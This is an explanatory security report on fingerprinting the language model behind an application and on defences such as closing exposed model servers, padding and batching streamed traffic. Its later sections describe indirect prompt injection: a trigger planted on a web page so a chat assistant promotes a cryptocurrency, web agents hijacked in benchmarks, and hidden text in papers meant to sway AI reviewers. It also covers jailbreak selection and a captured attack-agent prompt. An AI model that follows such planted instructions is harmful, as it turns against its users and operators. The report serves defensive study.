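# Defences against LLM fingerprinting: monitoring, rate limits and layered security, and what they can and cannot prevent

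## What LLM fingerprinting is and how it works

LLM fingerprinting is the practice of working out which large language model (LLM) runs behind an application when the operator has not named it. The evidence comes from the application's behaviour, including the wording of its answers, the form of its refusals and sometimes the timing of the text as it arrives. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) define the goal as identifying the specific model "down to its version", so naming only the developer, such as OpenAI, would be a partial answer. The term comes from network security, where scanners such as Nmap infer a remote machine's operating system from how it handles unusual packets.

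A customer asks the help assistant on an online shop's website about returning a pair of shoes. The shop's software puts a system prompt before the question, a block of standing instructions that may set the assistant's name, its tone and the topics it should decline. The software may also look up the returns policy and add the relevant passage, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model takes all of this as input and either writes a reply or first calls a tool, such as a search of the order database. A filter may check the reply before the customer sees it. The model and the software around it make up the LLM stack. The shop may run the model on its own servers or rent it from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, but in both cases the customer sees a chat window with the shop's name on it.

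Operators often withhold the model's name. They want to be free to change models and, as Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) note in *AdaptPrint*, they hope to reduce their exposure to model-specific attacks. Attackers therefore have a motive to identify the model during reconnaissance, when they gather information about a target before attacking it.

Customers also have reason to fingerprint models, because many buy access through resellers and cannot see whether they are getting the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigates this problem. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) built a test for such buyers. It repeatedly asks a model for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, in four languages and tallies the replies. Models differ in how often they produce each answer, so the tally is good evidence of which model is answering, even though a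 single reply is almost none. Bruckner found one flagship service, sold under a proprietary brand, whose tallies matched those of an openly downloadable Qwen model.

### Varieties of fingerprinting, and what the word leaves out

In active fingerprinting, the observer sends queries, called probes, to learn what is running. In passive fingerprinting, the observer only watches outputs or traffic produced by somebody else's queries. Bhardwaj and Mishra (2025), in *Invisible Traces*, call roughly the same two kinds "static" and "dynamic". They point out that the passive kind matters when an application calls a model internally and outsiders can see the result but not control the input. Passive fingerprinting doesn't require readable text. *LLMs Have Rhythm* (2025) identifies models from the intervals in network traffic between tokens, the word fragments in which a model emits its answer.

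*Say Shibboleth* adds a harder case, called blind, in which the observer is defending a server under attack by an AI agent. The defender sees only the requests and commands that reach the server, never the agent's text output. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that make an intruder fill in forms and write short records, and from these traces they identified the right model out of 15 with about 90% accuracy.

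Some researchers use "fingerprinting" for a related problem, working out whether one model was derived from another. People routinely retrain or compress an existing model and then redistribute it, and *SetPrint* (2026) examines whether a deployed model descends from a given source model. White-box methods can compare parameters or internal states, but they require access to the model file. Black-box methods use only the model's responses, which are also all that anyone outside an application can see.

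Watermarking also differs from fingerprinting, because a model's owner adds the mark deliberately. The owner might train the model to give an unusual reply to a secret trigger phrase, then check for that reply in a service suspected of using the model without permission. Fingerprinting in the sense used here relies on traits that nobody planted, so an outsider probing the shop's assistant does not need a secret phrase.

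### Why asking the model its name is unreliable

An obvious shortcut for identifying a language model is to ask it what it is. Security testers call the equivalent technique for servers banner grabbing, after the line of text, or banner, in which many servers give their software and version. Asking often works with language models. The LessWrong post *who do llms self identify as* reports how 190 models answered short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt. About 8% of the answers gave a name other than the official one, and the median model did so in under 1% of its answers.

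But the errors are concentrated in some models. About 60% of the 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, and a few did so most of the time. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, identified itself as Claude, Anthropic's model. DeepSeek V3 gave its name as ChatGPT. Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, answered ChatGPT to one prompt and DeepSeek to another. A low average error rate therefore does little to help someone identify an unlabelled assistant, because they can't tell whether it is one of the reliable models.

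Researchers disagree about why some models misidentify themselves. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found wrong self-descriptions in 7 of 27 models. They attributed these to hallucination, the fluent invention of false statements, because the models' outputs did not otherwise resemble those of the models they named. That comparison is good evidence that the models were not relabelled copies, but weaker evidence that they had not learned from text another model wrote. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *LLMmap*, favour learning from another model's text as the explanation for the small open models they tested. Kimi is also suspected of having learned this way. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it* cites Anthropic's report that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, had trained on millions of exchanges with Claude.

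Newer models seem to be getting better at identifying themselves correctly. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) wrapped questions about identity in stories, puzzles and pictures, followed up when a model dodged, and counted the conversations that ended in a flat first-person claim to be something else. Across 16 models, the share ranged from 0% to 82%. It fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. The questions were designed to trip the models, so these rates don't measure how often a model fails when asked plainly. Another language model also did all the final judging, and a manual check found it inconsistent at telling flat claims from hedged ones.

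A single line in the system prompt can make a model give a different name, even if it would otherwise always identify itself correctly. Hidden instructions are common enough to interfere with research. The earlier survey *Some models don't identify with their official name* had to drop 25 models because every provider it could use to access them added its own.

Asking a model repeatedly to identify itself is still unreliable. Bhardwaj and Mishra automated the process, using one model to keep rephrasing the question and a second to score the replies, and got the right identity 31.6% of the time. On the same simulated applications, LLMmap, which treats a model's statements about itself as one clue among several, scored between 72% and 75%.

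### How LLMmap chooses its probes

LLMmap is the best-known active method and the reference point for most later work. Pasquini and colleagues released it as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. LLMmap sends eight probes to an application, converts the answers into a list of numbers, and compares that list with what it has learned about known models.

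The difficulty is that the same model answers differently in different applications. The paper gathers the causes under the term prompting configuration, which covers the system prompt, the sampling settings that control how much randomness goes into each answer, and frameworks such as RAG or chain-of-thought, where a template tells the model to reason in steps before answering. The outsider knows none of these. In symbols, an application takes a query $q$ and returns an output $o$:

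$$O(q) = o, \qquad o \sim s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q))$$

Here $v$ is the unknown model version and $s$ is the unknown prompting configuration. The sign $\sim$ means that $o$ is a random draw, so repeating a query can return different text. The task is to identify $v$ with as few queries as possible, whatever $s$ is.

A good probe then has to meet two demands. Different models should answer it differently, which the authors call inter-model discrepancy. If $d$ measures the distance between two answers, the ideal query is the one that makes the average distance between two different versions $v$ and $v'$ as large as possible:

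$$q^* = \arg\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[\,d(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q),\, \mathrm{LLM}_{v'}(q))\,\big]$$

And one model should answer it in much the same way wherever it runs, which is intra-model consistency. For a fixed version $v$, the average distance between its answers under two configurations $s$ and $s'$ should be as small as possible:

$$q^* = \arg\min_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[\,d(s(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)),\, s'(\mathrm{LLM}_v(q)))\,\big]$$

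A useful query gets different answers from different models but consistent answers from any one model, and these requirements conflict. The AdaptPrint paper gives two examples of queries that are not much use. A request for a romantic poem gets varied answers from different models, but also from one model asked twice. A question about who won a particular Nobel Prize gets a stable answer, but nearly the same one from every model. The formulas describe what to look for, but the researchers did not solve them directly. They collected about 50 promising queries, some handwritten and some generated by ChatGPT, and ran a simple greedy search for a small set that worked well together.

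Some candidate queries ask the model to describe itself, for example by giving its maker or the size or cutoff date of its training data. The answers are often false, but they can still distinguish models. When asked for its name, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi. Asking who created the model gave more consistent answers than asking its name, because system prompts affected the answer less.

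Other probes provoke refusals. Developers train most models to refuse harmful requests, and each model has its own usual wording for a refusal. This training overrides the system prompt, so the wording stays stable across applications. Mildly controversial questions draw on the same training but produce a considered paragraph instead of a one-line refusal, which provides more text to analyse.

Some probes use odd input, such as a sentence that switches language halfway through, which one model will continue in English and another in Spanish. Strings of random characters did badly as probes on their own, but adding weak queries like these to a varied set could raise accuracy, because they pick up differences that appear only for certain models or configurations. Some probes also include wording borrowed from prompt injection, text that makes a model follow the sender's instructions instead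 of the operator's. In one example this raised accuracy by 4%. It helped most with questions about identity and did little for harmful requests, which the model already refused consistently.

### From answers to a name

After collecting the eight answers, LLMmap uses a ready-made text-embedding model to turn each query and each answer into a vector of 1,024 numbers. Texts with similar meaning and style get similar vectors. LLMmap joins the two vectors for each exchange, shrinks the result to 384 numbers, and feeds all eight results into a small neural network that combines them into a single vector for the whole session. The order of the exchanges doesn't affect this vector. Only this network needs training, and at about 30 megabytes it runs on an ordinary computer.

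The next step depends on whether the list of candidate models is fixed. In closed-set identification, the list is fixed, and the network's final layer assigns the session to one of the models included in its training data. This tends to be the more accurate option, but the network will mislabel any model outside the list as one of those on it.

Open-set identification works without a fixed list of models. The network learns to produce similar vectors for sessions with the same model, even under different configurations, and dissimilar vectors for sessions with different models. LLMmap uses a session's vector as a signature, finds the nearest signature in a database and returns its label. A user can add a newly released model without retraining the network by querying the model under several configurations and storing the average of the vectors. Nmap's users expand its database of operating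 systems in a similar way, by contributing signatures.

### Test results, and how they have aged

Pasquini and colleagues tested the tool on 42 model versions. Six were leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, three from each, and the rest were the open models most downloaded from Hugging Face at the time. They simulated all the applications by combining 60 system prompts with a range of sampling settings and a dozen templates for RAG and chain-of-thought. They used half of these prompts, settings and templates for training and the other half for testing. Only a temperature setting of zero appeared in both halves, so the network could not score well by memorising how a model behaves under one familiar prompt. For training, they gathered 75 sessions per model, each under a different configuration.

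The closed-set classifier identified the correct version 95.35% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing among 42 versions. Its accuracy was at least 90% for every model except Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, where it was about 85%. Most of the errors on that model came from confusion with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which another company made by further training the same Llama model. Such errors can be expected from a method based on behaviour, since the two models behave alike in most ways.

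Open-set accuracy was 91.07% for models in the network's training data. In a stricter test, closer to how people would use such a tool, researchers trained the network on 41 of the 42 models, added the missing model's signature to the database and checked whether LLMmap could recognise it. They repeated this for all 42 models. Accuracy averaged 81.26%, ranging from about 72% for Qwen2-72B-Instruct to 88% for Llama-2-7b-chat. A separate check tries to detect models that have no entry in the database, and it was right a little over 82% of the time.

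These scores are dated, since the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are from 2024 or earlier. Later tests of LLMmap have found lower accuracy. Bhardwaj and Mishra, using new system prompts and a different set of models, measured 74.8% with eight queries. They also describe complications that a simulation with one model per application leaves out. A service may send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, or have one model edit another's draft, in which case the eight answers do not all come from a single model.

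The most recent comparison, AdaptPrint (Li et al., August 2026), tested LLMmap on 12 newer models under 18 system prompts, many of them long and modelled on real services. With reference signatures taken under one general-purpose prompt and 27 candidate models, LLMmap ranked the right model first 36.6% of the time. With references drawn from the other system prompts and only the 12 target models as candidates, the figure rose to 57.4%. Neither result is close to 95%, though the lower one is slightly unfair to LLMmap, because a single reference prompt rules out the averaging over configurations that the LLMmap paper proposes, and Li and colleagues were promoting a rival method.

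The rival method, AdaptPrint, did much better on the same targets, with 80.6% and 87.0%. It uses an auxiliary model to write questions suited to the service instead of relying on fixed probes, so a shopping assistant gets questions about shopping. The tool asks every candidate model the same questions. It also gives each candidate the first part of the target's answer to continue, then compares the continuation with what the target wrote. The assumption is that a long stretch of a model's own prose steers it more strongly than an unseen system prompt does. In a preliminary experiment with four small models, each model generally predicted its own past answers better than the other three did. In a last round, the tool asks a follow-up question with the whole exchange as context.

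Twenty-seven candidates is a short list, though. The survey of self-identification started from 238 models on OpenRouter, a single marketplace, and an application may run a model that isn't on any list. To allow for this, AdaptPrint accepts its best match only when the gap between it and the second-best match is wide enough.

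## Which parts of an LLM stack reveal themselves besides the model's answers

LLMmap and AdaptPrint both make a best guess at the model from the text it produces. On some servers an outsider doesn't need to guess, because the software that runs the model returns a list of model names to anyone who requests it. Many assistants will also describe their functions to any user who asks, and even when an answer is encrypted, the sizes and timing of its packets depend on the model.

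### Serving software and gateways

An operator that runs its own model needs a program to load it and handle network requests. Ollama is a popular choice. Operators that use several models often add a gateway such as LiteLLM, which takes requests in one format and passes them to the right provider or local model. LangServe publishes applications built with the LangChain toolkit as web services.

Some of this software describes the installation through endpoints, which are fixed addresses for requests. On an Ollama server, one endpoint returns the software version and another returns the installed models. Many products offer a model list in the format OpenAI uses, so the same request works on all of them. The programs also have well-known ports, the numbers that direct traffic to a particular program on a machine. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, lists 11434 for Ollama,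 4000 for LiteLLM and 8000 for LangServe. A scanner can therefore try the same few requests on every address on the internet. Zenity's decoy servers logged about 31,000 reads of model lists between February and June 2026.

Whether such a request succeeds depends on the settings. According to Ollama's documentation, its local interface does not require authentication. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. An operator can open it to other machines by changing one setting, but this does not add authentication. According to Zenity, LiteLLM's defaults are riskier because it accepts connections from any network unless the operator restricts it, and the operator has to set up authentication manually. Zenity found that LangServe also leaves some endpoints unauthenticated, but it typically accepts outside connections only when explicitly configured to.

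LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) counted 12,269 Ollama servers open to the internet with no authentication. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a later scan by the security company Rapid7, which found 7,675 open servers in November 2026. Different companies made the two counts, so the lower figure is not evidence of a decline. On 54.8% of the servers Rapid7 found, the model list contained traces of outsiders. Some entries were markers that visitors had left, a few with the server's own address in the name. Visitors can do this because an open Ollama server lets anyone load, copy or create models as well as list them. Some of the servers may be honeypots, decoys that record who contacts them. Censys' *Ollama Drama* raises this possibility because many apparently open instances were in a single Amazon network, and some of those machines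 ran an implausible number of unrelated services.

A model list is usually better evidence than a model's own statement about its name, because it comes from the server's files. But if several models are installed, the list doesn't show which one answers the operator's customers. If outsiders have altered the server, some of the listed models may not be the operator's.

Exposure is growing quickly across AI software. In July 2026 Censys (2026), which scans the whole public internet, counted more than 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Exposed LiteLLM installations nearly doubled over the same nine months. Censys's full report, published in October 2026, gave lower counts for the period, with a 63% rise from 164,088 to 267,915 across 44 products (Pogorelec, 2026).

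These totals include much more than model servers. The most common product, with 113,926 hosts, is n8n, a workflow automation tool that can connect AI agents to other services. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran a release affected by at least one critical vulnerability. Sabin (2026) points out in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* that this does not establish that an attacker could exploit those installations. The counts do show how easily an outsider can identify this software, because Censys had to recognise each product over the internet to count it.

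An operator that rents its model from a provider has no model server to expose. The customer's browser connects to the operator's website, which then contacts the provider over a connection the customer can't see. A model list is a problem only if the operator runs a gateway and leaves it open.

### The assistant's description of itself

Even when outsiders can't reach the server, a public assistant still has to accept questions from strangers. In June 2026 Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reported what such assistants disclose when asked. Its researchers questioned assistants on more than 170 sites from a list of the 500,000 most popular internet domains. They sent single, direct questions, without using prompt injection or trying to build up a conversation.

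| Subject of the question | Share of successes | Content of the successful answers |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant can do | 85% | Tasks, product areas and workflows |
| Which requests it must refuse | 40% | Categories such as legal advice or internal systems |
| Whether it can search documents or a knowledge base | 54% | All said yes |
| Whether it takes in material from ticketing or documentation systems | 56% | 37% of them said yes |
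| Whether it has access to private or confidential data | 73% | None said yes |
| Whether it can act through connected tools | 45% | 24% of them said yes |
| Which tools it has (asked of a smaller group) | 50% | Lists or descriptions of tools |

Akamai counted a reply as a success when it answered the question, even if the answer was no. This matters most for the question about private data, where every success was a denial. For tools, if 45% of replies answered the question and 24% of those confirmed that tools existed, only about 11% of all replies confirmed it. The knowledge-base figure is the strongest in the study because every answer counted was an admission.

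An answer can also be false, just as a model can give the wrong name for itself. Akamai's researchers checked some cases by hand and found assistants that denied having sensitive data but described tasks that would require it. An attacker would have to compare several answers, or try the function, before relying on any single answer.

Akamai sells a product, Firewall for AI, that it says detects this kind of questioning, so it has a commercial reason to present ordinary questions as the start of an attack. Operators also want customers to have much of the information that Akamai measured. The shop's assistant would be less useful if customers couldn't find out from it that it can look up orders. The operator can instruct it not to list internal tool names, but a customer who receives an order's status still learns that the assistant has access to order data.

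The study covered only assistants that shops and other businesses had bought from specialist vendors. Akamai expects custom-built assistants to disclose at least as much, because it believes vendors invest more in protection, but it did not test any. It also did not try longer conversations, which would probably extract more information.

### Packet sizes and timing in encrypted traffic

Someone who cannot use the assistant at all may still be able to watch its traffic. An internet provider can do this, and so can the owner of a café's wifi network. The usual encryption for web traffic, TLS, hides the text from them but leaves its length visible. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

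$$\text{size(ciphertext)} = \text{size(plaintext)} + C$$

where $C$ is a small constant. This would reveal little if the server sent each answer whole. Most assistants stream their answers instead, sending each piece of text as the model produces it so that the user can start reading. Suppose a server sends "You", " can" and " return" in three separate packets. An eavesdropper who subtracts the fixed overhead learns that the pieces were 3, 4 and 7 characters long, counting spaces, and also sees the pauses between them.

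Both measurements depend on the model. A larger model generally takes longer to compute each token, and its design also affects the speed. The sizes of the pieces and the order in which they arrive depend on how the model divides text into tokens and on the typical wording, formatting and length of its answers, which vary with training.

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (September 2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models, 100 times per prompt, and recorded only the time, size and direction of every packet. A classifier trained on these records identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

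The most useful features described bursts, which are unbroken runs of packets in one direction. The size and duration of bursts, and the gaps between them, reflect how the server divides up an answer. When the test used one recording per prompt, burst features alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all 168 features. Packet sizes alone gave 87.8%, and timing alone gave 66.5%.

Some of this signal may come from the serving software. The smallest burst in an answer stayed nearly the same size for any one model, but there were eight different sizes across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that the server could cause this by adding extra records to the stream, and they describe the result as a fingerprint of the whole deployed system. Training also matters, since the classifier easily separated two models built on the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen base.

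The conditions favoured the observer. All ten models had between about 3 and 15 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server, and the test was closed-set, meaning that the correct answer was always one of the known models. Doubling the list to 20 models reduced accuracy slightly, to 92.2%. The tests did not include the large commercial services or establish whether a signature learned on one operator's hardware would identify the same model on another's.

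Accuracy fell much further, from 93.2% to 69.5%, when the researchers added instructions before and after each request without changing its meaning. Changing the temperature, which controls randomness, lowered it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. An application could make both changes automatically. But the classifier was trained on each model under one fixed configuration, and an observer who trained on varied ones, as LLMmap does, might recover some of the lost accuracy.

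### What it costs to disguise the traffic

The main countermeasures at the network level are padding, which adds filler to each packet, and batching, which holds back several tokens and sends them together. Pouryousef and colleagues discuss both but do not test them. The available measurements come from attacks that try to infer what a user asked, so they are only a rough guide to how well padding and batching would hide which model is in use.

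Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, tried to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Padding every packet to the same size reduced the attack's accuracy by 98%, but each packet carried 230 times as much data. Padding by random amounts reduced accuracy by 70% and increased the data by up to 8.7 times. Sending the text in batches reduced accuracy by up to half without adding data, but users see the text arrive in chunks.

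In many modern systems, packet sizes can still reveal information when every token is padded to the same length. These systems save time with speculative decoding, in which a quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together. The number of tokens that pass the check changes from one step to the next, so packet sizes vary too. Wei and colleagues could identify prompts more than half the time despite the padding.

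McDonald and Bar Or tested weaker defences against a different attack, which detects conversations about money laundering. They scored the attack on a scale where 100% means perfect separation of those conversations from others. On GPT-4o-mini, random padding lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and sending tokens in batches of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8%. Injecting fake packets had a similar effect but typically required two to three times the traffic. GPT-4o-mini was unusually hard to protect, and batching removed most of the risk for most of the other models they tested.

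OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI accepted these drawbacks and deployed fixes between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them. Other providers declined or did not reply. *NetEcho* (2025) explains that batching still leaves a pattern because an observer can measure the combined length of each group of tokens.

An operator can also stop streaming and send each answer in one piece. In the Pouryousef benchmark, the total volume of a response identified the model only 23.1% of the time, compared with 86.9% for the sizes of its bursts. That suggests most of the signal would disappear, although the total delay would remain visible and users would have to wait for the full answer. An operator that rents its model can do this only on its own connection to the customer, because the provider decides how the text reaches the operator.

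The operator therefore has the most control over what its servers reveal and the least over what the model reveals. It can take a model list off the public internet without changing the service, but any answer the assistant gives will be text characteristic of its model.

| Part of the stack | Signal | Who can observe it | Can the operator remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving software or gateway | Open port, version number, model list | Anyone who can reach the server | Yes, by restricting network access and requiring authentication |
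| Instructions and filters | Stated functions, topics the assistant refuses | Anyone who can use the assistant | Partly; customers need some of this information |
| Knowledge base and tools | Admissions that they exist, results that depend on them | Anyone who can use the assistant | Partly; the assistant can withhold a list, but its results still give clues |
| Streamed traffic | Packet sizes, bursts and pauses | Anyone on the network path | Partly, at a cost in data or delay |
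| Model | Wording, style and form of refusals | Anyone who can read its answers | No, as long as the assistant gives the model's answers |

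## What an attacker gains from knowing the model

Identifying a model does no damage in itself, but it can reduce the effort a later attack takes or make the attack harder to notice. An attacker who knows the model can look up weaknesses others have found in it, or practise on another copy before returning to the application. Knowing the version number of the serving software can help an attacker find published flaws in that software. Attackers can also use this kind of information to choose which servers to steal computing time from.

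### Looking up known weaknesses

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore the restrictions its developer trained into it. A jailbreak that works on one version may fail on the next, so an attacker who doesn't know the version has to try several. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, expects attackers to use a fingerprint to pick jailbreaks already known to work on the identified version (quoted in Mello, 2026, *LLMmap puts its finger on ML attacks*).

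Some weaknesses are unrelated to refusals. Pasquini and colleagues mention glitch tokens, fragments of text that make a particular model behave erratically. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of Sphere Technology Solutions, whom Mello also quotes, points to the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. If the window is small, a very long message might push out the operator's instructions, which for the online shop's assistant would include the list of topics it should decline.

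Lindner and Mastrogiacomo describe possible attacks rather than incidents they investigated. Without knowing the model's name, an attacker could still discover a small context window by sending longer and longer messages. Knowing the name saves the attacker that trial and error, which is a bigger advantage if someone is monitoring for such probing.

For server software, the version number is useful to an attacker because public catalogues list the known flaws in each release. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes an automated attack tool whose instructions the cloud security company Sysdig captured in June 2026. One stage identified the exact product and version from a server's banner. Another checked these against known vulnerabilities and discarded those that did not apply, and later stages wrote and tested an exploit. Every target Sysdig saw was on a private practice network, so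 the case is evidence of how such a tool works, but not of how many victims it has.

Attackers also try to exploit published flaws in LLM software. Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit a known flaw in LangFlow, a program for building LLM applications, one day before the same actor moved on to an Amazon cloud account. Knowing the model's name doesn't help with an attack like that, because it targets the software around the model, which the operator can update or take off the public internet.

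### Preparing the attack somewhere else

The LLMmap paper demonstrates how an attacker can use the identification of a model in an attack. Pasquini and colleagues ran HuggingChat, an open-source chat interface that can search the web, on their own machines. They connected it to the open model Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct and gave the model a randomly chosen system prompt. The simulated attacker did not know which model was running and wanted the assistant to promote a cryptocurrency to another user.

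The method was indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, rather than typing them into the chat.

The demonstration had three steps:

1. **Identify.** The attacker sent LLMmap's eight probes through the ordinary chat window. The open-set version of the tool ranked the correct model first.
2. **Prepare elsewhere.** The attacker downloaded the same model and ran an optimisation program on it. The program used the model's parameters to work out a piece of text, called a trigger, that made this particular model likely to obey whatever instruction accompanied it.
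3. **Return once.** The attacker put the trigger and the instruction on a web page about a subject the victim was likely to look up. When the victim asked about that subject, HuggingChat retrieved the page and the model recommended the cryptocurrency.

The operator of such an application would have received eight slightly odd questions and, some time later, an ordinary question from a different user. The optimisation in between took many failed attempts, all on the attacker's computer, where a cap on queries to the application could not slow them. Without the model's name, the attacker would have had to make those attempts on the application itself, where the operator could log them.

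An attacker can't download a closed model such as GPT-4o, but can buy access to it from the company that makes it. Pasquini and colleagues point out that the attacker can then practise through OpenAI's own interface without touching the target application. They add that such interfaces typically don't limit the number of prompts. Providers do, however, ban accounts for abuse. The provider can see the attacker's preparation, but may have no way of telling that the eventual target is a shop's AI assistant.

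The demonstration was a single success on one small model in a simulation, and the paper gives no success rate for the whole sequence. The attacker's private copy also contains only the model, without the shop's system prompt, filters and tools, so a trigger that works perfectly on the copy may fail on the real application. For example, a filter that blocks suspicious web pages would stop the attack, and the attacker would have had no chance to test against it.

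### How much tailoring adds

Identifying the target model helps an attacker mainly if attacks prepared on one model work less well on others. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 measure how much success an attack loses when it moves to a different model.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports tests of attacks on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. The agents worked in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems, and some of the material they read contained planted instructions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the action the attacker wanted, such as sending an email.

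Attacks prepared on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, while those prepared with direct access to GPT-5 succeeded only about 5% of the time. An attacker who knows that an application runs GPT-5 can get the same access by opening an OpenAI account.

In the same experiments, attacks prepared without knowledge of the user's exact task did at least as well as attacks written for one task. An attacker targeting the shop therefore wouldn't need to guess what a customer will ask. Access to the model's parameters didn't improve results either. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, a method that only sent queries and read the answers succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 24.1% for a method that used the parameters. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to the parameter-based method's instability on a reasonable computing budget. A closed model therefore isn't necessarily safe from tailored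 attacks just because nobody can download it.

How much less often an attack succeeds on a different model also depends on how the attacker built it. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) compared a standard method that uses the model's parameters with one designed to produce attacks that work on many models. Moving the standard attack to Llama 3.1 cut its success rate from 58.6% to 5.55%. The success rate of the attack designed to transfer fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. An attacker using the second method would still benefit from knowing the model, but could do fairly well without knowing it.

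*Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) found a similar split when authors hide text in their scientific papers to get better scores from AI reviewers. An author usually doesn't know which model will review the paper. Blunt commands that worked very well on a DeepSeek reviewer raised the score GPT-5 gave by only 0.15 points, while a less conspicuous style of text raised it by 1.04.

An attacker may also be able to skip identifying the model. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured how many of the tasks on which an injection hijacked one model also succeeded on another. For injections that succeeded against GPT-5, the average was 82.5%, with a peak of 90% on Claude Sonnet 3.7. For those that succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a much easier target, it was 39.1%. Injections that work on the most robust model thus tend to work on weaker ones too. An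 attacker could therefore develop injections against the most robust model available and use them on an application without knowing which model it runs.

This is compatible with the results from Hofer and colleagues, who moved attacks from small open models to the far more robust GPT-5. But the 82.5% covers only injections that had already succeeded on GPT-5, which take more work to find. An attacker who knows the target is an easier model can skip that work. When the target is one of the most robust models, there may be no harder model to practise on, and the attacker has to prepare against the target itself or accept a low success rate.

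### Attacks that work without the name

Noah Stone, head of content at the security company GreyNoise, doubts that a fingerprint adds much. He told Mello that it mainly makes model-specific jailbreaks more efficient, because the attacker can choose a known technique instead of guessing. He also pointed out that prompt injection has worked in many documented cases where the attacker did not know the model. Stone thinks identification matters most for agents, where knowing a model's tendencies helps an attacker manipulate it into using its tools.

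A large public competition supports the first part of this view. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) invited people to attack 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. The organisers replaced the models' names with random labels that differed between participants. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. They broke every model at least once, with success rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several families of models.

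The competition had no comparison group that knew the models' names, so we can't tell from it how much the names would have helped. Participants could also make up for not knowing the names by sending an attack to the target, reading the response, revising the attack and trying again. On average, each of them did this almost 600 times. The attacker in the LLMmap demonstration avoided this visible trial and error. Some of the attacks were also specific to one model. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 that had succeeded against a Qwen model but did not transfer to any of the closed models.

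The second part of Stone's view is harder to assess. All the scenarios in the competition involved agents, and participants hijacked them without knowing which model they faced. But each participant could see the conversation so far, the tools the agent had used and the exact action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would need separate reconnaissance to learn details such as tool names. A description of an agent's tools may therefore be as useful to an attacker as the name of its model, and Akamai's survey found that some assistants describe their tools when asked.

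Stone makes a stronger case about where a successful attack does the most harm. If the shop's assistant can only answer questions, an attacker who knows the right jailbreak can make it write something embarrassing. If it can also issue refunds, the same knowledge could cost the shop money. Mastrogiacomo's worst case is a model that helps decide which employees get access to which systems, because manipulating it could give an attacker new permissions inside the company.

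### When any working model will do

Some attackers want the model itself, to use without permission at somebody else's expense. Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to run paid models, and estimated that a victim could lose up to $46,000 a day. The practice has since spread to models that companies run on their own servers. An open Ollama server is attractive because, as Clark notes, it has no usage quota and generates no invoices.

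In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported on a honeypot its researchers had set up to look like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses (Poireault, 2026, *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*). Most of these requests probed model endpoints, tried to use stolen keys or searched for exposed configuration files (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*).

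That summer one group sent the decoy the complete instructions for an attack agent. The instructions defined about 74 tools for jobs such as scanning the internet, stealing databases and controlling hijacked machines, and they allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The group intended the stolen model to do the planning. Using a stolen model saves attackers money, hides their identity and keeps a provider from banning their own account.

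The attackers expected a live model and, without checking, sent their entire working prompt to a honeypot, which recorded it and ran none of the tools. The prompt included text meant to override the safety training of commercial models, so they had thought about how a model might refuse. But since they mistook a decoy for a working model, they had probably not used fingerprinting to identify a specific model version.

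The tool that Sysdig captured in June supports the same conclusion. It requested at least seven models by name from an exposed Ollama server. Three, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were commercial models that Ollama does not offer, and the other four were open models. Clark concludes that the tool could work with any model service, and that its operator had pointed it at a free server instead of a paid one. The operator needed a model capable enough to follow the instructions, but several very different ones seem to have been acceptable.

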